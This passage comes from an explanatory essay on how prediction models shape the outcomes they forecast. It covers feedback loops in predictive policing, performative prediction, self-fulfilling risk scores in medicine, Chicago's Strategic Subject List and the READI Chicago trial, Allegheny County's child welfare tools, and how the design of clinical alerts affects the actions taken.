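The Markup (2021) notes that the study didn't use any predictions PredPol had made for a police force. Other critics objected that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime and that people don't always use drugs at home, where the survey estimates placed them. Lum replies that the loop would appear even if the starting data were perfectly representative (*FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, the human rights group where both researchers worked). That is correct, but the loop depends on the 20%, which was an assumption.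 The simulation shows how the algorithm reacts to extra records from targeted places, but it doesn't measure how many extra records real patrols produce.

### Two districts with the same crime rate

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the loop to an urn model simple enough to solve. The urn starts with a red ball for each recorded crime in district A and a black ball for each one in district B. Every day the department draws a ball, sends its only officer to the matching district, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same color.

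The table shows one possible run. To keep it short, the officer finds a crime on every visit to either district.

| Day | Records in A and B | Chance of a patrol in A | Officer goes to | New records in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 50% | A | 2 and 1 |
| 2 | 2 and 1 | 67% | A | 3 and 1 |
| 3 | 3 and 1 | 75% | B | 3 and 2 |
| 4 | 3 and 2 | 60% | A | 4 and 2 |
| 5 | 4 and 2 | 67% | A | 5 and 2 |

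After five days, district A has a 71% chance of the next patrol, although the districts are identical. A's share of patrols eventually settles at a level that depends on luck. If each district starts with one record, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, so half the time one district ends up with more than three quarters of the patrols.

With a longer history, the starting records matter more than luck. If past enforcement left 60 records in A and 40 in B, A's expected share of patrols stays at 60% forever. On average, the loop neither worsens nor corrects this bias, because new records arrive in proportion to patrols.

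The outcome is more extreme if the crime rates differ at all. Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols. A department might have good reasons to concentrate patrols on B, but it would be wrong to infer from its records that A has almost no crime.

This can take a very long time. If both districts start with 100 records, B typically reaches two thirds of the patrols only when it has about 200,000 records, which one officer making daily visits would need nearly 8,000 years to collect. The loop runs faster when the gap in crime rates is larger, or when the model discards old records so that each new one counts for more. Ensign and colleagues simulated both conditions with estimates for the two Oakland areas that had the most recorded drug crime. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would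 have sent 56.7% of officers to the first area, but after 1,000 simulated days that area had practically all of them.

### Correcting the records

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the records from heavily patrolled places. Suppose the department sends 90 patrols to A and 10 to B, and every patrol finds one crime. The records show 90 crimes in A and 10 in B only because of where the officers went. If the department drops 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B, it keeps nine from each, and the records correctly show the districts as similar. Giving each record less weight where there are more patrols has the same effect without discarding data.

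The correction works on the data, so a department can use it without access to the software's code. It made PredPol's simulated forecasts fluctuate around the right level. But the department has to know how its patrols were distributed, and the method assumes that an officer is equally good at finding crime in every district.

The department also has to separate discovered crime, which officers come across themselves, from reported crime, which residents call in. Residents can report a burglary whether or not a patrol is nearby, so these records need no such correction. They also greatly weaken the loop. If reported crime makes up half the weight of the data and reflects the true rates, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B 53.6% of the patrols in the example with rates of 10% and 11%. The correct share is 52.4%, and with discovered crime alone, B's share would eventually reach 100%. The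 runaway result therefore applies mainly to offenses that police find themselves, such as drug possession.

Reported crime has its own biases. Isaac cites a study of American survey data from 1973 to 2005 in which victims had reported only about 40% of nonlethal violent incidents and 32% of property crimes, and non-white victims had reported at lower rates. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá in which models predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims reported less. Police conduct can also affect reporting. Isaac cites an estimate that residents of minority neighborhoods in Milwaukee made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat Frank Jude.

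An ordinary map of past crime can create the same loop as a sophisticated model. Semsar and colleagues compared the two in a 300-day simulation of Baltimore. The predictive models were more accurate and less biased on average than traditional hot spots policing, but their bias grew faster, so they might do worse over a longer period. In some versions the bias was toward over-policing white neighborhoods, which suggests that a city can't assume its records are skewed the way Oakland's are.

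### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

The best field evidence comes from a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used the trial to look for racial bias. Every day, PredPol's algorithm and a human analyst each marked 20 boxes of 500 by 500 feet on a map. Officers received one of the two maps at random, without knowing who or what had made it. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

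Across the three divisions, the ethnic mix of people arrested was almost the same on both kinds of day (p = 0.70). The total number of arrests didn't change significantly either, but arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled.

| People arrested inside the boxes | Analyst's map | Algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 82 | 182 |
| Latino | 67 | 112 |
| White | 20 | 32 |

(These are totals for the three divisions, adjusted for the number of days in North Hollywood.)

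The algorithm's boxes also had about twice as many reported crimes, so arrests per crime did not rise. Black people made up 56% of those arrested in the algorithm's boxes and 49% in the analyst's. The difference was not significant (p = 0.40), but there were too few arrests to rule out a moderate shift.

Isaac, who notes that Brantingham and Mohler founded PredPol, reanalyzed the figures as arrests per resident and reported a significant increase for Black people. The reanalysis is unconvincing because a district's population is the same on both kinds of day, so it can't explain a difference between them. The tests also appear to treat rates per 100,000 residents as numbers of arrests, which would make a rise from 2 to 9 arrests of Black people in one division look far more certain than it is. Isaac makes two stronger objections, that the trial counted arrests for every kind of offense, not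 just the three in the forecasts, and that failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none.

The trial couldn't test the feedback loop, because both maps drew on the same city's records and any bias that built up in those records could have affected both. It also used an analyst's hot spots as the comparison, rather than policing that ignored past crime. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on stops and searches that didn't end in arrest, and couldn't tell whether arrests were already biased under both maps.

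The Los Angeles and Oakland results are compatible because victims report most burglaries and car thefts, whereas police discover much of the drug crime they record. Brantingham and colleagues say pessimism may be warranted if a model uses arrests or offenses that officers have discretion over. Arrests doubled inside the boxes, so a model trained on arrests would have learned that its own boxes were twice as dangerous.

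### Forecasts that change the outcome

In the urn model, patrols change the records but not the amount of crime. An action can also change the outcome itself, as police agencies hope patrols will. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. One of its examples is a bank that charges more interest to borrowers it thinks are likely to default, which makes them more likely to default.

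Let θ stand for the settings of a model. An ordinary machine-learning problem has a fixed distribution of data, D. In performative prediction the distribution is D(θ), because it depends on which model the organization deploys. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's error on a case Z, its average error after deployment is

PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(Z; θ) ], with Z drawn from D(θ).

A model θ* is stable if no other model has a lower average error on D(θ*), the data that θ* produces. Retraining a stable model on the latest data gives the same model.

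Suppose 6% of a bank's borrowers would default at its lowest interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises interest enough to add 0.4 points to the default rate. The bank first forecasts 6%, and 8.4% of borrowers default. After retraining the model, it forecasts 8.4%, and about 9.4% default. With further retraining, the forecasts approach 10%, where they match the default rate. The model is then stable and calibrated, but 4 in every 100 borrowers default only because the bank raised interest rates in response to its forecasts.

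Nothing in the bank's new data would reveal this. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce never contradict them. A stable model also may not have the lowest error. If the bank forecast 0% for everyone, its average squared error would be 0.06 instead of 0.09, because fewer people would default. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove that a stable model can have a higher average error after deployment than any other model.

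Minimizing that error isn't safe either. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which finds existing patterns, from steering, which pushes people toward outcomes that are easier to predict. For example, a bank that could make every borrower default would predict default perfectly.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining leads to a stable model if the data change only slightly when the model changes and the error function meets certain mathematical conditions. When people react strongly to the forecasts, the forecasts can swing back and forth. For example, if a navigation app reports that a road is clear, drivers may fill it, and the next report may send them all somewhere else.

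### Accurate forecasts that harm patients

A hospital can harm patients with a model that seems to get better after deployment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of radiotherapy for people with terminal cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital reserves it for the patients it expects to live longest. Its model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner. But fast-growing tumors also respond better to radiation, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit.

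The table adds invented figures for 100 patients with each kind of tumor.

| Tumor | Survive six months if treated | Survive six months if untreated | Survivors when everyone was treated | Survivors under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 70% | 70% | 70 | 70 |
| Fast-growing | 50% | 30% | 50 | 30 |

The policy causes 20 deaths within six months, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because withholding treatment widened the survival gap that the model had predicted. The AUC, the usual measure of how well a model tells survivors from the rest, is the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, counting ties as half.

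A calibration check would at least reveal that something had changed, since the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors and only 30% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, it either changed nobody's treatment or changed treatment only where that made no difference. A loss of calibration can therefore be a sign of benefit or harm. The proof covers a simple case, in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one.

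Retraining the model, the usual remedy for lost calibration, would hide the harm in this case. The new model would correctly predict 30% survival for untreated patients with fast-growing tumors, and the hospital would continue not to treat them. The model would be stable in Perdomo and colleagues' sense.

### Good forecasts that look wrong

Successful prevention has the opposite effect. Suppose a model correctly identifies 1,000 patients with a 20% risk of a heart attack and another 1,000 with a 10% risk. Doctors give the first group a drug that halves the risk. Both groups now have heart attacks at a rate of 10%, so the model's AUC falls from 0.60 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would recommend scrapping the model, even though its predictions led to treatment that prevented 100 heart attacks.

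Retraining would be harmful here too. The new model would predict a 10% risk for everyone, doctors might stop prescribing the drug to the first group, and that group's risk would return to 20%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI nevertheless focuses on predictive performance.

Old models can have a similar problem when an organization introduces a helpful action for other reasons. Raji and colleagues call forecasts "zombie predictions" when they overestimate risk because the model predates the action. For example, a score that a court developed before it began texting reminders to defendants will probably overstate how many now miss hearings.

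Some actions hide the outcome completely. If a judge jails a defendant until trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have come to court. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. If the court jails everyone who gets the highest risk scores, it can't check whether those scores were right.

### Choosing actions that keep the data usable

When two actions work about equally well, an agency should prefer the one that doesn't change how the outcome is measured. A court records who appears at a hearing in the same way whether or not it sent a reminder, so it can compare the two groups fairly. A police department that sends patrols should log where officers spent their time, keep crime that officers discover separate from crime reported to them, and judge the results by something other than officers' own records. The researchers in Jersey City judged results by sending their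 own observers to the streets.

A randomly chosen comparison group shows both whether the forecast was right and whether the action helped. In the Philadelphia experiment, the program also made forecasts for control districts but showed them to nobody, so the researchers could measure accuracy without the patrols' influence. For hospitals, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to randomly chosen clinicians and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. A police department can send a few patrols to randomly chosen places to collect data on areas that the model's predictions would otherwise leave out.

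If the action works, people in the comparison group miss out on its benefits. When there are too few places for everyone, a lottery among similar cases can choose the comparison group without increasing the number who miss out. If an action clearly saves lives, it would be wrong to withhold it just to collect data unaffected by it. The agency can still compare two versions of the action, or introduce it in different places at different times.

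The model should predict the outcome under a stated action, such as a 20% risk without a drug and a 10% risk with it. These estimates remain true when doctors change whom they treat, whereas a single figure of 20% or 10% is right only under one treatment policy. To keep both estimates current, the hospital needs data on recent patients who took the drug and similar ones who didn't. If doctors prescribe it to everyone above a risk threshold, only a comparison group can provide data on similar untreated patients.

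## Risk scores about people, used for enforcement or for help

Chicago has tried both enforcement and help, using forecasts built from the same police records. In 2013 its police department listed people at high risk of being murdered and let local commanders decide what to do about them. In 2017 a nonprofit began offering jobs and therapy to men at high risk of gun violence, some of them identified by a similar model. The programs also differed in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the action, but researchers have studied each one in detail.

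### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) describes the first version of the police list, known as the Strategic Subject List. A team at the Illinois Institute of Technology had built a model that counted a person's links to murder victims. A direct link was an arrest alongside someone who was later murdered, and an indirect link was an arrest alongside someone who had been arrested with a later victim. The model estimated a higher risk of being murdered for people with more links or more recent ones. Police staff revised the list using their own intelligence and sent 426 names to the city's 22 districts in March 2013.

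Headquarters suggested that commanders use the department's existing anti-gang programs where possible, but gave them no other specific instructions. The researchers watched 48 presentations at the department's management meetings, and nobody mentioned the list in more than two thirds of them. Senior officers gave little advice, but it included finding ways to detain listed people for longer, instead of arresting them for minor offenses and releasing them at once.

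In most districts, officers only made contact with listed people, by visiting their homes or speaking to them if they happened to see them. In one district, the commander or a deputy went with someone from a nonprofit that coordinates services for former offenders, and told people or their families about the risk. Saunders and colleagues questioned whether the program as a whole counted as a prevention strategy.

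To measure the list's effect, they compared the 426 people on it with others who had similar scores and arrest histories but whom the police had left off. Over the next year, listed people were about 50% more likely to have a recorded contact with an officer. They were not detectably less likely to be shot or murdered, but police were 2.88 times as likely to arrest them for a shooting.

Both findings are uncertain. The estimate for being shot is consistent with anything from a 63% fall in the odds to a 75% rise. The estimate for arrests is based on nine listed people and five in the matched group, and its 95% interval runs from about 1.2 to 6.7. The arrest result was the only significant one among five outcomes, and a standard correction for five tests would raise its p-value from about 0.01 to about 0.07. Police staff had also used their own intelligence to choose names for the list. They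 may already have suspected some of these people of violence, and matching on arrest records can't correct for that.

The police said the arrests happened because officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. The data fit this explanation, since the extra arrests didn't come from the extra contact on the street. According to Fortune (2016), Hollywood similarly told The Verge that the list "just got lost" among the department's many other initiatives until police needed to find suspects. Police were then using a list of likely victims as a source of leads. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that this may have served justice by identifying more of the shooters, but they counted arrests, not convictions, so we can't tell from their study how many of the nine were guilty.

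Three of the 405 people murdered in Chicago during the year were on the list, so it could hardly have changed the city's murder rate. Monthly homicides fell by about four when the list appeared, but Saunders and colleagues found similar falls when they ran the analysis as if the list had started in earlier months, so the decline was already under way.

### How the list grew and ended

Later versions predicted whether someone would be the victim or the offender in a shooting within 18 months, so a single score covered both people who needed protection and people who were a danger to others. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that nearly 400,000 people had scores by July 2018, because the model scored everyone police had arrested in a four-year period. People who had been shot but never arrested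 had no score, even though an arrest for speeding could be enough to get one.

The department used the scores for both help and enforcement. The scores guided referrals to "custom notifications", visits meant to connect people at risk with social services. They could also count toward selection for a program in which police and prosecutors tried to jail repeat offenders. Several senior officers, however, told the inspector general that the visits were the model's only purpose. KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims* reports that police also used the scores to choose people for targeted busts.

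The visits offered help, but under the department's own order, someone who had received one could also face harsher charges after a later arrest. This made false alarms more harmful, because a person who was never going to be involved in a shooting could be charged more severely for something unrelated.

The department shut the program down on November 1, 2019, a month after its federal grant ended. The grants totaled $3.8 million. The scores had not been updated for almost two and a half years when a new model replaced them in January 2019, and nobody had evaluated versions two through five. The department had never obtained the algorithm from the university, so it couldn't have continued the program alone. The inspector general recommended that any successor treat arrests and convictions differently, restrict access to the scores, and set out in advance what officers may use them for.

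### Predicting who will be shot

Chicago's records can support a much better forecast than the first list. Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, trained a model on 20 years of arrest and victim records and used it to rank 327,181 people with recent police contact. Almost 17% of the 500 people with the highest scores were shot in the following 18 months, 106 times the rate for the average Chicagoan. A much simpler linear model, using ten facts about each person and the interactions between those facts, found about 90% as many victims among the 4,244 people it ranked highest.

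Heller and colleagues chose to predict who would be shot because police records cover shooting victims well. People with gunshot wounds usually go to a hospital, and Illinois law requires hospitals to report those wounds. Most shootings never lead to an arrest, so nobody could check whether a model trained on arrests had identified the actual offenders.

Predicting victims avoids that problem, and the forecasts were about right on average for each racial group. But the model had no score for a third of the city's 4,244 shooting victims, because they had too little recent contact with the police. Accuracy for each group also doesn't determine who should get a service. Offering one to everyone with a score above a high cutoff would mostly reach young Black men and almost no women, so it could miss many victims of domestic shootings.

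About 83% of the top 500 were not shot. Heller and colleagues argue that this many false alarms are acceptable for a voluntary service, where the main loss is a place that someone else could have used, but may be unacceptable for police stops, which can infringe on a person's liberty and harm the neighborhood. They also point out that a high score might not meet the legal standard for a stop or an arrest. The model predicts who will be shot, while proactive policing is designed to restrain people who will shoot others. The two groups overlap, but the study does not measure by how much.

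The same forecast can justify a very expensive service. Heller and colleagues estimate that each gunshot injury costs society about $2.3 million. Around 84 of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk were shot, so a program that halved the risk would prevent about 42 injuries, worth $96 million. It could cost up to $190,900 per person and still pay for itself. However, when READI Chicago began, there was little evidence that any such program worked.

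### Jobs and therapy for men at high risk

READI Chicago offered men 18 months of subsidized work, at up to 29.5 hours a week, and cognitive behavioral therapy in small groups three mornings a week. The therapy taught them to notice the thoughts that lead to violence and to slow down during a conflict. The job gave them a legal income and a reason to attend. Outreach workers mediated disputes and helped with housing or legal trouble.

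In *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (2023), Bhatt, Heller and colleagues tested the program in five of the city's most violent neighborhoods. Between August 2017 and March 2020 they randomly assigned 2,456 men to receive an offer or to be in the comparison group. A model picked some of the men from police records, outreach workers recommended others, and the rest were leaving jail or prison or were on parole. The model was related to the one Heller and colleagues later described, but it predicted a mixture of being a victim of gun violence and being arrested for it. Nobody passed information about the men to the police.

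The men from all three sources were in great danger. Before the trial, 35% had been shot, and the men averaged more than 17 arrests each. Over the next 20 months, men in the comparison group were shot or murdered about 11 times per 100 men. Many of the men were also willing to take part. Of those offered the program, 55% started it, and participants generally worked about three quarters of the weeks available to them.

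The main test was an index that averaged three measures: shootings and murders of the men themselves, their arrests for shootings and murders, and their arrests for other serious violence. The index fell slightly, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). By the standard the researchers had set in advance, the trial didn't show that READI reduced serious violence.

The separate measures moved in different directions, and the results were much better for the men whom outreach workers had recommended.

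| Measure | All participants | Recommended by outreach workers |
|---|---|---|
| Main index, in standard deviations | −0.05 (p = 0.21) | −0.13 (p = 0.02) |
| Arrests for shootings and murders | −65% (p = 0.13) | −79% (p = 0.02) |
| Shot or murdered | −18% (p = 0.7) | −43% (p = 0.06) |
| Arrests for other serious violence | +13% (p = 0.7) | Small fall, very uncertain |

(Effects are for men who started the program. All p-values except the first are adjusted for multiple tests. The 65%, 79%, 43% and 0.13 come from the paper's final version and the rest from a draft of January 2023.)

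The 65% fall in arrests for shootings and murders is the most quoted figure, but it deserves some caution. It amounts to about two fewer arrests per 100 participants, or roughly 14 in the whole trial. UChicago Crime Lab (2025) describes the three-part index as pre-registered, but Bhatt and colleagues explain that their original plan combined these arrests with arrests for other violence. They separated the two after seeing how often the men were involved in shootings. The change barely affected the index, but the original grouping would have combined the fall in arrests for shootings with the rise in arrests for other violence.

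A cost-benefit calculation makes the program look much more successful. In the final version, Bhatt and colleagues weight each crime by its estimated cost to society and find savings of $182,000 to $916,000 per participant (p = 0.03), or 4 to 18 times the cost of the program. They had planned this analysis in advance, and it makes sense to count a murder for more than a robbery, but the weighting lets a few rare events determine the total. The higher figure also counts each arrest as several crimes, on the assumption that police never solved the others. Only about 5% of Chicago's nonfatal shootings led to an arrest in 2016, so at that rate one fewer arrest would count as 20 fewer shootings.

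As Bhatt and colleagues say, a city choosing what to fund doesn't have to wait for p < 0.05. On this evidence, READI is reasonable to fund and a strong candidate for a second trial, though it isn't proven to prevent shootings. The pandemic cut the trial short and suspended the jobs for several months, so the trial was a weaker test than planned.

### What outreach workers added to the algorithm

The effects differed significantly between the three sources of referral (p = 0.03), and men chosen by the algorithm showed no clear benefit. The model put their average chance of involvement in gun violence within 18 months at 14%, compared with 9% for men chosen by outreach workers. But in the comparison group, the two sets of men were about equally likely to be involved. Outreach workers evidently knew about dangers that didn't appear in police records, such as a dispute that had just begun.

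Participation may explain part of the difference in results. Of the men chosen by outreach workers, 78% started the program, compared with 37% of those chosen by the algorithm, many of whom were hard to find. The low participation rate also makes the estimate for the algorithm's group very imprecise, so that estimate doesn't show that the program failed them. Outreach workers said they looked for men who were "ready" to change and passed over some who were still set on revenge or unwilling to attend sober. They could also keep supporting men they already knew.

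The best candidates for the program may be men whom both the outreach workers and the model would pick. Three quarters of the men the outreach workers recommended had below-average risk scores or none, and the program had almost no effect on violence among these men. The improvement came from the minority whom the model also rated as high-risk. There was no similar improvement among the high-risk men whom only the model had chosen.

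Bhatt and colleagues call this finding exploratory because the groups were small. It still illustrates the difference between choosing people by their risk and choosing them by how much the help would change their outcomes. The model could identify men in danger but had no information about who would turn up. Outreach workers were better at judging who would turn up than at ranking the danger. Heller and colleagues think the workers chose mainly by who was likely to accept the offer, which isn't the same as choosing those who would benefit most.

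### Two scores for families in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used similar predictions for compulsory and voluntary action. Its two tools both estimate the chance that the authorities will remove a child from home.

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, introduced in 2016, helps staff on the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate. State law requires an investigation when a report alleges serious abuse, but leaves the county some discretion over other reports, most of which concern neglect. The tool uses the county's own records, including earlier child welfare cases and time in jail, to give a score from 1 to 20. The highest scores lead to an investigation unless a supervisor overrides them. Parents can't opt out. The county doesn't show the score to the investigator who visits the family, so that it won't influence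 the investigator's findings.

Hello Baby, which began in 2020, supports parents of newborns. Every family can use its basic services, and the county uses a score to decide which families to approach with more intensive help, such as regular home visits. Parents can refuse the help and can opt out of scoring, but a parent who misses the notice is scored without having agreed to it. The county promised to keep these scores out of child abuse investigations.

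| | Family Screening Tool | Hello Baby |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts the score | A report to the hotline | The birth of a child |
| What it can lead to | An investigation | An offer of support |
| Can parents refuse? | No | Yes |

Both models predict removal, which caseworkers and a judge decide, so their scores reflect which families the system has separated in the past as well as which children were in danger. This matters less for Hello Baby, where a mistaken score leads to an unnecessary offer of help, than for the screening tool, where it can lead to an investigation.

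Researchers at Stanford University evaluated the screening tool in 2019 by comparing periods before and after its introduction. They found that staff became somewhat better at identifying children who needed further help, without investigating more families overall. The comparison wasn't randomized, so other changes at the agency could have contributed. A 2022 study led by Carnegie Mellon University found that if staff had followed the algorithm alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children referred for investigation would have been 20 percentage points. Staff reduced it to 9 by departing from the scores. Because an investigation can lead to compulsory measures, their freedom to disagree with the algorithm was an important safeguard.

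Neither study shows whether a dollar spent on offering help early protects more children than a dollar spent on choosing whom to investigate. To find out, the county would have to measure injuries and neglect among similar families under each approach. Counting removals wouldn't be enough, because a program can lead caseworkers to remove fewer children without making children any safer.

### The case for looking for causes

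In *Interventions over Predictions* (2018), Chelsea Barabas and colleagues argue that the debate over whether criminal risk assessment tools are accurate or biased misses a more basic question about their purpose. Courts use the tools to predict what a person will do. Barabas and colleagues go further than asking agencies to attach kinder actions to these scores, and would use the same data to find out why people offend and what would help them stop.

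Their argument begins with the harm that punishment can do. If people lose their jobs and homes because they are jailed, some of them may become more likely to offend again. A court that jails people for their high scores would then help make its own forecasts come true, like the bank that charged risky borrowers more interest.

Barabas and colleagues therefore want researchers to use machine learning to search for factors that might drive crime, such as addiction or unstable housing, and then test whether changing one of these factors changes the outcome. The test is essential because a factor can predict crime without causing it, just as tutoring predicted dropping out of school.

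READI followed roughly this approach. Its designers began with a theory that men shoot each other partly because they lack legal work and make decisions in anger. They built a program around that theory and tested it with random assignment. Testing whether a program works can be hard even when the theory is plausible and the program is well run. With more than 2,400 men in the study, the result on the main index was still too weak to give a clear answer.

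The trial also shows why prediction can't be dropped altogether. Shootings are so rare, even in Chicago, that a trial among ordinary residents would need an enormous sample. Heller and colleagues calculate that a study would need 680 people to detect a halving of the risk if it drew them from the riskiest 1% of those with scores, and 1,092 if it drew them from the next 1%. Research into the causes of a rare outcome and remedies for it therefore often depends on a good forecast of who is in danger. Barabas and colleagues, who want such research, are right that the forecast shouldn't be the final product.

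### Limits of offering help

Even a voluntary offer can do harm when it is based on a risk score. Heller and colleagues warn that it can stigmatize people or put them in further danger. Rivals who see a man talking to an outreach worker might think he is involved in a feud. A new mother may take an offer of extra support as an accusation that she is likely to harm her baby. In READI, some participants had to cross rival territory to get to work, fights were frequent, and there were occasional shootings at the program's sites.

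An agency can reduce this harm by having someone the person is likely to trust make the offer, and by not announcing a score that the person can't check. Offering a basic version to everyone, as Hello Baby does, makes acceptance less revealing. The offer must also be safe to refuse. The program wouldn't really be voluntary if the county treated a parent's refusal as a warning sign, or if police brought harsher charges after a visit, as they could in Chicago.

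Low uptake is a more serious practical objection. Suppose a program halves the risk for everyone who joins, and an agency offers it to Heller and colleagues' top 500. It would prevent about 42 gunshot injuries if all of them joined, but only about 16 if 37% did, as among READI's algorithm referrals. The second figure assumes that those who joined were at the same risk as the rest, and the people who refuse may well be in the most danger. Refusal also reduces costs, because an agency doesn't pay wages to men who never start. It would probably be more useful to spend money on finding people and winning their trust, since outreach workers' own referrals joined at twice the rate.

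Compulsion can have larger effects, and sometimes it is the only adequate response. Offender-focused policing had the largest estimated effect of any tactic in the Philadelphia trials, and it relied on surveillance and arrest warrants. A baby can't accept an offer of help, and a parent who is starving or beating one may refuse every visit. It would be irresponsible to offer only voluntary help in such a case.

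These cases justify compulsion because there is evidence of a particular danger, such as an injury, a witness or a credible threat. A high score is much weaker grounds. Of the 500 Chicagoans the model placed at greatest risk, five in six weren't shot, and the model provided no evidence that any of them was about to shoot someone else. Allegheny County's use of its screening tool is closer to defensible, because someone has already reported a concern about a specific child and the score only helps decide whether to look into it. If nobody has reported a concern about a newborn, the county only offers help.

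## How a prediction reaches the person who must act

Every organization that uses a model has to decide how to deliver the model's output. Allegheny County, for example, kept its screening scores from investigators. These choices can change the results even when the model and the recommended action stay the same.

### Four ways to deliver a score

The least intrusive design is to provide information that staff can look up. In a 2015 trial at an American hospital, doctors received a page about patients with sudden kidney damage, with a link to a website of treatment guidelines. *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury* reports that staff didn't visit the site more often or manage the patients differently.

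A passive display puts the score where staff are already looking, such as an icon beside the patient's name. An interrupting alert opens a window that the user has to deal with before carrying on. A default takes effect unless somebody overrides it. Raji and colleagues give the example of a law, HB463, that requires judges to follow a risk score's recommendation or record a reason for departing from it. (They place it in Kansas, but HB463 is a Kentucky law.)

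The designs differ most in what happens when a busy person does nothing. If the score is on a website or in an icon, no action follows. A pop-up at least has to be dismissed, while a default action goes ahead unless the person cancels it.

### An icon or a pop-up at Vanderbilt

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) compared two of these designs in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where staff didn't routinely ask every patient about suicide. A model used patients' records to estimate their risk of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days. Over six months in 2022 and 2023, it put the risk at 2% or more for 561 patients, in 596 of 7,732 visits.

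The study randomly assigned visits to one of two ways of telling the clinician that a patient's predicted suicide risk was elevated. In 289 visits, a window popped up and prompted the clinician to assess the patient's suicide risk in person. In the other 307, a side panel showed the words "elevated suicide risk score", and the same window opened only if the clinician hovered over them.

| | Pop-up | Icon only |
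|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician decided to assess the patient | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Assessment recorded in the notes | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The rate of decisions to assess the patient was about 11 times as high. Walsh and colleagues describe the difference as 18-fold, which is a ratio of odds. The gap in recorded assessments is smaller because nearly half of the clinicians who clicked that they would assess the patient left no record of an assessment. Some may have forgotten to record it, and others may have clicked just to close the window.

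The icon may have been no better than no prompt. A year earlier, without one, clinicians in the same clinics had recorded assessments in 8% of visits by patients with similar scores. That comparison isn't randomized, so it doesn't show that the icon made things worse.

The trial couldn't show whether either design prevents suicide attempts. It was too small, and the researchers found no attempts in either group in the 30 days after the visits. Even if 1% of flagged patients attempted suicide within a month, a trial would need nearly 5,000 patients in each group to detect a halving of that rate.

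The absence of attempts is surprising because the average predicted risk was just over 3%, which would mean about 19 attempts among the 561 patients if the model were accurate. Assessments can't explain the difference, because clinicians recorded no assessment in 96% of the icon-only visits. Either the model greatly overestimated the risk in these clinics or the hospital's records missed attempts that happened elsewhere. The trial is strong evidence that a pop-up makes clinicians respond to a score, but it doesn't show whether the score warranted a response.

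### Kidney alerts that didn't save lives

More action helps patients only if the action is useful. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested a pop-up at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. The pop-up appeared when blood tests showed that a patient's kidneys had suddenly got worse, so it reported an existing problem instead of forecasting one. Doctors often miss the condition because it has no symptoms.

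The researchers randomly assigned 6,030 patients to alerts or usual care. Clinicians who could write orders saw the alert every time they opened the patient's chart until they agreed or disagreed with it, which silenced it for 48 hours. Within two weeks, 21.3% of patients with alerts had died, received dialysis or developed worse kidney damage, compared with 20.9% of the others. With alerts, clinicians recorded the diagnosis more often (70% against 63%) and ordered intravenous fluids slightly more often, but consulted kidney specialists at the same rate.

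The hospitals' results differed in a worrying way that the average didn't show. At the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 of the patients, 15.6% of those with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those without. Wilson and colleagues tested whether fluids (too much can harm patients), drugs, specialist consultations, the type of clinician who saw the alert or the number of other alerts explained the deaths, but none did. They suggest that the alert may have distracted clinicians from more important care, or led them to give unnecessary treatment for fear of being sued. Large teaching hospitals may also have safeguards, for example against wrong drug doses, that small hospitals lack.

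This is a serious warning, but the evidence is weaker than the p-value of 0.003 suggests. The researchers had planned to compare the hospitals, but they grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the results, and they call the finding "hypothesis generating". Across all six hospitals, 8.9% of patients died in each group. Compared with the usual-care rates, there were about 27 extra deaths among patients with alerts at the non-teaching hospitals and about 27 fewer at the teaching hospitals. The difference at the teaching hospitals wasn't significant, and it would be odd if an alert that barely changed treatment caused as many deaths at some hospitals as it prevented at others. However, the death rate with alerts at the non-teaching hospitals was also higher than their rate before the trial, which was 8.6%, so an unusually low death rate in the usual-care group can't be the whole explanation.

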